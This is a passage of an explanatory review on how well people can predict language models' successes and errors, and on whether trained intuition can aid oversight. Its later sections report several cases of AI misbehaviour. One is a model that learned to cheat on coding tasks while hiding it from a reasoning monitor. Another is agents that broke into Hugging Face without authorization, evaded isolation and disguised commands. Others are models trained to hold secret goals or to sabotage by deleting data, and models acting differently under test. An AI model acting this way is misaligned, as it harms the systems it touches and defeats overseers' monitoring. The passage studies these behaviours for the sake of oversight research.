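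Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, reached a less favorable result. They planted a faulty argument at the start of each model's reasoning and judged 49.7% of the results from 12 models unfaithful, mostly because the model changed its position without explaining why. A model also fails this test if it ignores the planted mistake without saying so and answers correctly, so the figure doesn't mean that half of ordinary reasoning text misleads readers.

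*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's answer is often settled in a single step, well before the reasoning text ends, and that the later steps don't change the answer's probability. A reader would be wrong to treat those later steps as causes of the answer, but can still find the answer in them.

Untrained people can notice some problems in reasoning text. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) had 800 people each read one piece of reasoning about whether the behavior in a picture and a short description was acceptable. Participants reported an error in 69% of the texts with a planted contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, compared with 15.5% of the texts without errors. When the text left out an important step, only 39% noticed. They also noticed fewer errors when the text sounded confident.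 The study tested how well people check an argument, not how well they predict a model, but it suggests that readers are much better at spotting errors in what a text says than at noticing missing steps.

Training can change how much a model's reasoning reveals about its behavior. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) started with a small model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks without revealing it in its reasoning. An automatic monitor that read the reasoning caught 1.4% of the cheating. The researchers then rewarded the model for reasoning that carried more information about its output, and the monitor caught 37.4% of the cheating while falsely flagging 3.9% of the honest attempts. A version trained only to write more produced reasoning of about the same length, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of its cheating, so length was not the main reason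 for the improvement.

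## Guessing a language model's strengths from a few answers

People often try a language model on a few questions and then decide what else to use it for. They judge each other in the same way. For example, MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* says that if a friend keeps correcting people's grammar, you would also expect that friend to be good at constructing sentences. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) use the term "human generalization function" for how people go from one answer to expectations about other questions. People generalize in fairly regular ways, but this can mislead them because a model that answers one question well may fail on a similar or easier one.

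### How one answer changes expectations

In the survey by Vafa and colleagues, people read a question and estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. Each person did this for 15 pairs of questions, which took about 12 minutes. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, and their subjects included law, chemistry and logic puzzles.

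For most random pairs of questions, the answer to one didn't change people's estimate for the other. So the researchers trained BERT, the network from the hotel-review study, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and used more of those in the next round. Seven rounds produced 18,480 judgments. For a final test, they collected at least eight judgments on each of 492 more pairs and used the majority response, which brought the dataset to about 19,000 examples.

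BERT predicted fairly well which pairs changed people's estimates. Given one pair that did and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly 81% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A rule based only on whether the model's answer was right scored 60%. GPT-4 scored 64%, and the paper suggests that larger models may have lost some of the information needed for this task. But GPT-4 was given only ten examples, while BERT was trained on all 18,480, so the difference in their scores is weak evidence about the effect of size.

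BERT's predictions also suggest how people generalize. On average, it predicted a 46% chance that a wrong answer would change someone's estimate, and a 32% chance that a right answer would. If a model fails an easy question, people tend to doubt it on hard ones too, but they infer little about hard questions when it gets an easy one right.

### Why a better model can do worse in use

An ordinary test uses the same questions for every model. In everyday use, people choose the questions, so a model's accuracy depends on their choices:

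accuracy in use = Σ *h*(*x*|*f*) · *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

Here *h*(*x*|*f*) is the share of people's use of model *f* that goes to question *x*, and *t* is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A better model answers more questions correctly, but it may also lead people to ask it questions it gets wrong.

Suppose an accountant has 300 jobs to do and can use one of two models. All the figures in this example are invented.

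| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Right on 100 simple sums | 100 | 100 |
| Right on 100 ordinary tax returns | 20 | 60 |
| Right on 100 difficult tax cases | 0 | 100 |
| Jobs the accountant gives it | Sums only | All 300 |
| Right and wrong on those jobs | 100 right, 0 wrong | 260 right, 40 wrong |

The accountant tries each model on one difficult case. The older model fails, so the accountant trusts it only with sums. The newer model succeeds, and because a person who can handle difficult cases can handle ordinary returns, the accountant gives it every job. The newer model is at least as good as the older one on every kind of job, but it gets 87% of the jobs it is given right, while the older one gets 100% right.

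Whether this matters depends on the cost of errors. If a right answer earns $1 and a wrong one costs $1, the newer model is worth $220 and the older one $100. If a wrong answer costs $10, the newer model loses $140. The older model is better when an error costs more than $4. But an accountant who knew to withhold the ordinary returns from the newer model would earn $200 with it, whatever an error costs.

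To look for this effect in real models, Vafa and colleagues used BERT to estimate what people would believe about a model after seeing one of its answers. They compared these beliefs with the model's actual answers on 500 sampled pairs of questions, scoring each one as follows:

score = *yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

Here *y* is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, *b* is the believed chance that it would be right, and *α* is the weight on errors. If an error costs *α* times what a right answer earns, using the model pays only when *b* is at least *α*/(1 + *α*). An *α* of 1 therefore describes someone who uses the model when they are at least 50% sure, and an *α* of 99 someone who needs to be 99% sure. The researchers rescaled the total so that perfect beliefs would score 1. These are the results for three of the eight models:

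| Confidence needed | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B), a small model | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models at 50% and the worst at 99%. A likely reason is that a strong model usually gets the first question right, which raises people's expectations for other questions, including those it will get wrong.

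The table does show the reversal, but the gap is only 0.013, which could be due to chance with 500 pairs. At 99%, nearly all the weight falls on questions the model got wrong, so the score roughly measures how much people doubted those answers. For both GPT-4 and Alpaca, it implies that people gave these wrong answers a little over a 60% chance of being right. The rescaling also means that GPT-4 gets no credit for making fewer errors. People may therefore be slightly worse at anticipating a strong model's errors, but the result doesn't show that GPT-4 would make more errors than Alpaca on the questions people chose for it.

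Llama-2 (70B) solved an economics problem but failed at basic arithmetic. It also worked out one player's position in a soccer puzzle but got another player's position wrong in a nearly identical puzzle. In both cases, people who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would also get the other question right.

### Are the same questions hard for people and models?

How hard a question is for people is a useful but incomplete guide to whether a model will get it wrong. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models, up to GPT-4, on addition, anagrams, geography, science and tasks such as reformatting text. They used features of each question, such as the number of letters in an anagram, to estimate how likely people thought an average person was to fail it. Models generally made more errors on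 questions people expected to be harder.

However, the models made errors even on the easiest questions. No model in the LLaMA family reached 60% accuracy at the lowest difficulty level. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on medium and hard questions, though it was almost perfect on science questions up to medium difficulty. So people couldn't assume that a model that solved hard problems in a subject would get the easy ones right.

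Checking the answers didn't make up for this. The people Zhou and colleagues asked to judge the models' answers often accepted wrong ones. They reliably caught errors only on easy additions and many of the anagrams, which are simple to check. They also didn't reject more answers as the questions got harder, although the models made more errors.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave ChatGPT 3.5 a set of 414 school math problems. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, but did no better on the problems people found easy than on the ones they found hard. Zhou and colleagues may have found a different result because their questions covered a wider range, with additions of up to 100 digits.

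People expected ChatGPT to struggle with the same problems as a person. The 911 participants who predicted its performance gave lower estimates for harder problems, though the drop was about half as steep as in another group's predictions about a person. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than a hard one, and gained more when it solved a hard problem than an easy one. Adjusting this way is sensible when judging a person, but it made their predictions about ChatGPT worse.

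### What is known about newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the survey by Vafa and colleagues with current models. Zhou and colleagues left out models that reason at length or use tools. In a follow-up document, they collected dozens of examples of similar failures in o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models. These models are also old now, and hand-picked examples can't show how common the failures were.

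*SciPredict* (2026) provides more systematic evidence in favor of human judgment. Language models predicted the outcomes of scientific experiments, and human experts rated how difficult each outcome was to predict and how feasible it was to do so without running the experiment. The models were more accurate on questions that the experts rated easier and more feasible, whereas the models' own ratings were a poor guide to their accuracy. However, the experts did not predict any particular model's answers.

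*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a model's performance varied greatly between prediction tasks based on the same dataset. So someone who sees that a model can predict one fact about the people in a survey can't assume that it can predict another.

Morris, Altman and colleagues write in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026) that leading models still fail at some tasks that most people find simple. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that people's intuitions about how AI behavior carries over between tasks are "dramatically off the mark". It supports this by describing abilities that models lack, such as monitoring their own thinking, not by measuring people's predictions.

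### Can people tell right answers from wrong ones?

Seeing a model's answer and explanation helps people surprisingly little in judging whether the answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o and estimate the chance that each was right. Given one right and one wrong answer, people would rate the right one higher about 59% to 60% of the time. The probability the models assigned to their answers, a measure of their internal confidence, would be higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' errors that the explanations didn't convey.

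People also overestimated how often the models were right on multiple-choice questions, perhaps partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about. As a result, GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its set right, and people who judged by their usual experience of such models would have expected more.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not clearly better at spotting them either.

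### Which corrections work?

Seeing a model's overall scores only partly corrects people's expectations. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on four topics. After each set, they estimated how many questions an AI or another person had answered correctly, and two thirds of the participants then saw the actual score.

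Without feedback, people expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 points per set and another person to beat them by 0.8. With feedback, their estimates improved over the first four to six sets and then changed slowly. By the end, they still rated a high-scoring AI about 0.6 points above an equally accurate person.

People were also slow to learn which topics the AI was good at. They noticed some differences, but their estimates for each topic stayed too close to the AI's overall average. They expected an AI's abilities in different topics to be more closely related than a person's, although the two varied in much the same way. Kelly and colleagues gave people only four sets of questions per topic and showed them total scores, so more feedback, or feedback on individual questions, might have worked better.

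Describing an AI in less human terms can help people learn when to rely on it. Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 people assign 60 math problems to either an AI or a person, and showed them after each choice whether the one they chose had solved the problem. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard ones. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 55% of participants ended up with this policy and 34% chose the AI for everything. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", 73% found the best policy and 15% chose the AI for everything. The problems were color-coded by type, so participants had only a few success rates to learn, which is much easier than working out where a model fails.

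Matching a model's wording to its internal confidence also looks promising. Steyvers and colleagues showed people explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's internal confidence. They then analyzed only the cases in which the wording happened to match. In those cases, people more accurately estimated how often the model was right and were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. But this only simulates the fix, because nobody used a model that always matched its wording to its confidence. People's own answers to the questions didn't improve, because they rarely knew enough to correct the model.

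This method also needs a good measure of confidence, and the model's own estimate may not be one. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every model tested overestimated how many of 1,140 programming tasks it would solve, although most did better than chance at predicting which ones.

A program could also predict where a model will succeed and show people its predictions. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), a language model trained on records of past answers estimated the chance that new answers were right, and its estimates differed from the actual accuracy by two percentage points or less on average. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes a profile of a model's abilities that can predict how well the model will perform on unfamiliar tasks. Neither result shows whether seeing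 such predictions helps people make better predictions themselves.

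## Does the skill carry over to another model?

No published study seems to have trained people to predict one neural network and then tested them on another. The closest research is on topics such as transfer of learning, spillover and model updates. Its results suggest that some knowledge of one language model should apply to the next, because language models share many of their mistakes. But people also carry over expectations that don't fit the new model, and knowing how one model fails helps much with another only if the two fail in many of the same ways.

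### Learning two systems at once

Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026), in *Transferable XAI*, come closest to a direct test. They had 400 people estimate the numbers a network would give for two related quantities, such as a patient's risk of diabetes and of heart disease. For the first quantity, everyone saw explanations made up of weights that showed how much each measurement counted. For the second, some people saw no explanation, some saw the first set of weights again, some saw a separate set, and the rest saw the first set with a note of how each weight changes.

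In one version, body mass index counted about the same for both diseases, and age counted 1.6 times as much for heart disease as for diabetes. Blood sugar had a much smaller effect on the heart disease estimate, in the opposite direction, so anyone who reused the diabetes weights would get the direction of its effect wrong.

People who saw how the weights change generally did best on the second quantity. Interviews with 30 students in two smaller studies suggest that people who get no explanation for the second system tend to reuse the first system's weights. One student copied them by their position on the screen, even for measurements that the first system didn't use.

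This is good evidence that people carry knowledge over, sometimes wrongly, but it doesn't measure how much they learned about the second system from the first. Trials on the two systems were mixed together, and people got feedback on both, so they were learning the second system directly. The main score measured how closely people matched the simple formula behind the weights, not how closely they matched the network. A single network produced both estimates. Only a second experiment, with 222 people, used two separately trained networks, which predicted the same quantity from partly different measurements.

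### When a better version makes things worse

An update replaces one model with another with the same name and job. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who uses a program to predict which patients will return to the hospital. The program is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor still trusts it on those patients and makes mistakes that the old version would not have caused.

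One experiment tested this with Marvin, the program that checks objects for defects. Players had 150 rounds, and Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% halfway through. For some players, the update only removed errors. If Marvin had been wrong about blue squares, for example, it might now be wrong only about small blue squares. These players earned more than before. For others, the update introduced new errors, and they did worse than players who kept the old, less accurate Marvin. Their results leveled off again once they had learned the new pattern of errors.

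The experiment shows that a more accurate program can leave its users worse off while they relearn it. It didn't include players who started with the new Marvin, so it doesn't show whether out-of-date knowledge is worse than none.

To measure how well an update preserves what users know, Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score:

compatibility = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right)

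A score of 1 means that the update introduces no new errors. The researchers trained small classifiers on 200 examples and then on 5,000, and averaged the scores over 500 runs. The larger training set made every classifier better overall, but compatibility was often low:

| What the classifier predicts | Logistic regression | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a convict will commit another crime | 0.72 | 0.53 |
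| Whether a borrower will fail to repay | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Whether a patient will die in the hospital | 0.40 | 0.76 |

The new versions got wrong 24% to 60% of the cases the old versions got right. But going from 200 examples to 5,000 is a drastic update, and these classifiers were tiny.

The compatibility score can also be high when knowing the old version's errors doesn't help someone predict the new version's. Suppose the old version is right on 80 of 100 cases and the new one on 85. If their errors are unrelated, the new version will be right on about 85% of the cases the old version got right, for a score of about 0.85. Even if all 15 of the new version's errors fell on cases the old version got right, the score would be 65/80, or 0.81.

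Developers can aim for compatibility. Bansal and colleagues added a penalty during training for errors on cases that the old version got right:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (ordinary loss on cases the old version got right)

The number λ is the weight given to new errors. The researchers could raise compatibility up to a point with little loss of accuracy, but beyond that point the loss grew.

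### Updates to language models

Language-model updates also introduce new errors. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 on whether their output met requirements such as being easy to skim. Most results stayed almost the same or improved, but 22.9% got worse. Large drops were almost twice as common when the prompt didn't state the requirement. One version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to write skimmable text without being asked than the version released three months earlier.

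People who rely on a model's unprompted habits may therefore be most at risk when the model is updated. These are also the habits people would learn by watching the model, since they can read the stated requirements in the prompt.

*MUSCLE* (2024) studied older model updates, including Llama 1 to Llama 2, and counted "negative flips", cases where the old version did well and the new one didn't. The rate exceeded 60% in some tests. Summarization produced many flips because its scoring is sensitive to small changes, so a high rate there doesn't mean most summaries became bad. Updates that improved a model slightly caused more flips than those that improved it a lot.

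*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found the same problem in models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. Newer versions got some judgments wrong that their predecessors had got right, and major updates could be very disruptive. Minor updates within a generation were sometimes more stable, but this depended on the prompt. For nearly all model families, new errors were much more common with one of the two prompts tested.

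*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that no single warning sign always predicts which answers a model update will make worse.

### How much do two models need to have in common?

Suppose models A and B are given the same 100 tasks and each fails 20 of them. A person who knows exactly which tasks A fails has to predict which tasks B will fail, and assumes they are the same ones.

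If the failures are independent, B fails on 20% of the tasks that A fails and on 20% of the rest. Both models then succeed on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of tasks and both fail on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so the person, who knows A perfectly, is right about B 68% of the time. They would be right 80% of the time if they knew nothing about either model and always guessed success.

| Tasks that both models fail | Predicting B from A's record | Always guessing success |
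|---|---|---|
| 4 of 100 (independent failures) | 68% | 80% |
| 8 of 100 | 76% | 80% |
| 10 of 100 | 80% | 80% |
| 15 of 100 | 90% | 80% |
| 20 of 100 (identical failures) | 100% | 80% |

A person who predicts that B will fail wherever A fails does better than the simple rule only if B repeats more than half of A's failures. The person gets one more prediction right than the rule for each failure that B repeats, and one fewer for each that it doesn't. The threshold is half whatever the models' failure rates are.

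This makes it hard to carry predictions over to a much better model. If model A fails on 20 tasks and model B fails on only 8, B can repeat at most 8 of A's failures. Predicting B's results from A's record therefore gets at least 12 tasks wrong, which is worse than the 8 errors from predicting that B will succeed on every task.

Knowing which tasks A fails can still be useful below the break-even point. If each model fails on 20 tasks and they share 8 of those failures, B fails on 40% of the tasks that A failed and on only 15% of the others. Someone with time to check 20 of B's answers would find 8 errors by checking the tasks that A failed, and about 4 by choosing at random. So A's failures are better treated as reasons to check B's answers than as firm predictions that B will fail.

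### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Different language models often give the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models and usually more options per question, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

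Two models from the same company agreed more on their errors, by 6.6 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2.2 on the smaller one. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on the larger leaderboard. These increases are modest compared with how far agreement between unrelated models already exceeds chance. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

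These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't show how often one model fails where the other does and can't be used directly in the example with models A and B. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) separately measures the chance that both models fail, given that at least one does, and the chance that their wrong answers match. In the example, the first figure is one third at the break-even point, where at least one model fails on 30 tasks and both fail on 10 of them. The second figure matters to someone who has to predict B's exact answer.

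Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure that allows for the overlap expected by chance:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here, agreement means that both models are right or both are wrong. Chance agreement in the example is 68%, so independent failures score 0 and identical failures score 1. The break-even point is (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.38. Goel and colleagues' measure also depends on whether wrong answers match and how much probability each model gives each option.

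One study measured how similar the mistakes of 130 models were, comparing each model with similarly accurate ones from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more alike their mistakes were. Harder questions explained little of this. If the trend has continued, knowing one leading model's errors should help people predict its rivals' errors more than it would have a few years ago.

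Evidence from newer models supports part of this. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models all failed together on about 3% of questions, in both a mixed set and a hard one. If each model failed independently on 20% of questions, all 15 would almost never fail on the same one. The rate was also far higher than one would predict from the correlations between pairs of models' errors. This finding rests on only 16 questions in one set and 6 in the other, and some of those may have had wrong answer keys. Still, learning to recognize questions that every model gets wrong would carry over very well to other models, though it would cover only a small share of any one model's errors.

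### General knowledge and quirks

Wang and colleagues cite the psychologist Edward Thorndike's old conclusion that transfer depends on the elements two tasks have in common. Language models probably share much of their training text, are trained by similar methods and have difficulty with the same kinds of questions, so what a person learns about these should be useful for many models. But one model's tendency to write skimmable lists may disappear in its next version.

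Someone who practices on only one model will find it hard to tell which of its tendencies are general. Vicki's tendency to answer "white" came from its training data, so another model trained on the same data might share it. A person who had practiced only on Vicki couldn't know this, and might think the tendency was unique to Vicki or common to all such models. Practicing on two or three models might work better, because the person would see which tendencies recur.

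Human studies that cover several models don't settle how much of the skill carries over from one model to another. People found the connections in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning text easier to identify than those in Qwen3-32B's, and they predicted how units respond about equally well in nine image networks. Both comparisons show how hard each model is for a newcomer. Models that are equally easy to predict can still behave in entirely different ways, so practice on one may not help with another.

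### People assume that algorithms are alike

People generalize from one system to another without evidence that the two are similar. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 people, mostly about government services. In one, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. The first group then rated how likely an algorithm working for Kentucky was to make mistakes too, and the second group rated a person working for Kentucky. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

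The gap was about as large among people who worked or had trained in technology. In another study, it did not vary with people's scores on a 16-question test of knowledge about AI. Participants thought algorithms were more like one another than people are, and this belief statistically accounted for most of the gap.

When participants read a short statement that different contractors had trained the states' algorithms, which therefore had little in common, their average rating of the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64. That was no longer clearly different from the 4.45 for a person. The drop also makes it less likely that reading about a failure, as everyone in these studies did, simply made participants distrust all algorithms.

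Longoni and colleagues call this overgeneralizing, which is probably a fair description for benefit programs built by different contractors. Generalizing from one language model to another could be partly right, because their errors do overlap. But the participants only rated how likely a mistake was, and someone can correctly expect a second model to fail sometimes without knowing which inputs it will get wrong.

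Other research similarly suggests that experience with one system can affect how people view others. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) reports that people judge AIs in general for one AI's immoral act. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes an earlier finding that people who had seen one algorithm perform badly became less willing to use unrelated ones.

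In everyday use, however, people may explore a new model. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) analyzed the chat logs of 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Their ways of phrasing requests had become consistent by their last sessions with GPT-3.5, then became more varied with GPT-4, much like those of new users. This suggests that people don't simply keep their old routines, though the logs don't show what they expected the new model to do.

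### The missing experiment

A proper test would train people on model A and test them on model B. As in the experiment with Vicki, people would get feedback during practice but not during the test. If they got feedback during the test, they would learn about B directly, as they did in Wang and colleagues' study.

The test would need at least two other groups, one with no training and one trained on B. The result could then be a share of the benefit that direct training gives:

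transfer = (score after training on A − score without training) / (score after training on B − score without training)

Suppose untrained people predict B correctly 55% of the time, people trained on B predict it correctly 75% of the time, and people trained on A 60%. Training on A then gives a quarter of the benefit of training on B, so transfer is 25%. If people trained on A score only 50%, transfer is −25%, which means the training made them worse at predicting B.

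A fourth group could train on a model very different from both A and B. Practice with any model may teach people something about the task, such as not to assume the model is always right. If this group did as well on B as the group trained on A, the improvement would have little to do with what A and B share.

The researchers should also balance the test questions so that B is right on half of them. In the example where A and B share half of their failures, someone who knows A's record does no better on ordinary tasks than someone who always guesses that B is right. On a balanced test, the first person would score about 69% and the second would score 50%.

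When people predict exact answers, the researchers should also score the questions on which A and B agree separately from those on which they differ. People who have learned only A's quirks will do well when the models agree but may do worse than untrained people when the models differ. If the models usually agree, these people could still get a good overall score.

Participants shouldn't see the models' names. In an experiment with 162 people, *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) sometimes described a model as more or less advanced than it was. How people's impressions changed after using the model depended on whether it had met their expectations, not on how well they had done their tasks. In a transfer test, researchers could tell only half of the participants that B is a different model, to see whether the warning stops them from expecting B to have A's quirks.

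One pair of models wouldn't be enough, because A and B might be unusually similar. The researchers could use two versions of one model, two models from the same company, and two from different companies. For each pair, they could train people on each model and test them on the other.

After the test, everyone could practice on B with feedback. People trained on A might start no better than beginners but need only ten examples to learn what takes a beginner fifty. A single test without feedback would not detect that benefit, which could help someone a lot if they have to learn a new model every few months.

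## Could trained intuition help oversee the most capable systems?

Trained intuition is unlikely to work as a filter on everything a capable system does, because even a very good predictor would raise too many false alarms. It may be more useful for deciding what to test and noticing odd results. The best evidence for this use is a single audit by one expert, and nobody seems to have tested whether practice at predicting models makes someone a better auditor.

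### Rare failures and false alarms

Most of the experiments described so far tested people on behavior that was common, or that researchers had made common by balancing the test. An overseer cares most about harmful actions, which may be very rare.

Suppose 1 in every 1,000 actions a system takes is harmful, and a person has learned to flag 90% of the harmful actions and only 10% of the harmless ones, which is better than people did in most of the experiments above. Out of 100,000 actions, the person would flag 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,990 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 10,080 flags, or 0.9%, would be correct.

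In general:

share of flags that are right = *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here *p* is the share of actions that are harmful, *h* is the share of harmful actions the person flags, and *f* is the share of harmless actions the person flags. With *p* fixed at 1 in 1,000, the results are:

| Harmful actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Flags per 100,000 actions | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
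| 90% | 10% | 10,080 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 10% | 10,090 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 1% | 1,089 | 8.3% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 190 | 47% |

Catching every harmful action barely changes the share of flags that are right. To get that share up to about half, the person would have to flag only one in 1,000 harmless actions. On a balanced test, where half of the actions are harmful, the person in the first row would be right on 90% of their flags, so a high score on such a test doesn't mean the person would be useful as a filter.

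The flags do have some value, since 90 of the 10,080 flagged actions are harmful, compared with about 10 in a random sample of the same size. If a second, equally good reviewer checked only the flagged actions, 1,080 would remain flagged, of which 81 would be harmful. But this assumes that the two reviewers' errors are unrelated, and language models used as reviewers tend to make the same mistakes.

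Rare failures are also hard to practice on. People learned a lot about Vicki from fifty examples, but fifty randomly chosen actions from this system would have only about a 5% chance of including a harmful one. Trainers would have to add harmful examples, and people might then expect harmful actions too often in real use.

### Long tasks, many agents and tests that look like tests

Errors add up over long tasks. If a job takes 500 actions and harmful ones occur at random at the same rate, about 39% of jobs will include at least one harmful action. The same person would raise about 50 false alarms per job.

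When there are many agents, people can't read everything they write. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without authorization. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. A person who spent 30 seconds on each would need more than 580 hours to read them all.

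The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable". The records were also not fully accurate, because in about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, an agent had made some commands look like different ones, though only on a small scale.

Practice at predicting one agent working alone might not have helped much, because the agents did things together that none could have done alone. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the others. One of the investigators, who had far more experience with such systems than most people, wrote about the incident in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

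Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. A person who practices on test transcripts could then learn to predict a model's behavior in tests but not in real use. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how well an automated auditor's transcripts pass for real use. In audits that looked for cheating on coding tasks, the average score was 4.6%, and it rose to 32.8% when the auditor had real instructions, tools and code. The more realistic audits didn't significantly change how often the models cheated, so the artificial setting may not have mattered much in this case.

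### What have experts managed to predict?

People are bad at predicting text word by word, even with practice. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess each next token in passages from the web and showed them the right one after every guess. The participants were right 29% of the time. GPT-3, then a leading model, was right 56% of the time, and a model about a thousandth of its size did better than every participant.

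Seven of the players made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%. They got much more feedback than people did with Vicki. But each score is an average over all of a player's guesses, so it doesn't show whether the player improved. The players had also been reading all their lives, so they had less left to learn than someone learning a new model's habits would.

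The test is only loosely related to oversight, because people were predicting human writing rather than a model's output. Tokens are also awkward for people, and the gap was considerably smaller when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole words. The result still makes it implausible that anyone could predict a model's output word by word, but an overseer doesn't need to.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 25 experts could predict which of two research ideas, such as two methods of getting a model to break its rules, would score better on a set of benchmarks. A version of GPT-4.1 trained for the task, with a program that looked up related papers, beat them by a large margin on language-processing research, where it was right 64.4% of the time.

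None of this tested trained intuition. The experts knew their field, but they hadn't practiced with feedback on one model or one kind of experiment, as people did with Vicki.

### Searching for a hidden goal

Audits are closer to what an overseer would do. In an auditing game, researchers secretly train a model to behave badly in some way, and the auditor has to find out what it does. The auditor can choose which questions to ask and doesn't have to predict every answer.

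*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how Anthropic gave AI agents an exercise it had earlier given to teams of human researchers. The task was to uncover a goal that a model had been trained to keep secret. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many agents working in parallel raised the success rate to 42%. Tools for examining the model's internal activity and searching its training data were key to success.

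The agents often fixed on an early theory, like the office worker who believed for six weeks that the manager set the color by hand. Running many agents helped because they didn't all start from the same wrong idea.

Similar figures for people are hard to collect. Someone who has played an auditing game knows its answer and can't play it again. Anthropic also considers it nearly impossible to recruit enough expert auditors for meaningful statistics.

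*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested AI auditors on a larger set of games. It trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as secretly favoring a country or deferring too much to users. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. When the agent could only chat with the model, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which had another model write many varied prompts and collected the replies, raised this to 58.0%.

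Some tools that produced useful evidence on their own didn't help the agent find the behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues give three reasons: agents may underuse a tool, fail to separate the useful evidence from noise, or fail to turn that evidence into a theory. Good intuition should help with the last two. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model and no longer new, so a stronger agent might have fewer of these problems.

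In one audit, a person did supply what the automated auditor lacked. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic prepared five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and trained three of them to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, but not to hide it. An automated auditor then produced about 2,100 transcripts of the models' behavior, along with scores and summaries. A researcher who does such audits for the company had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

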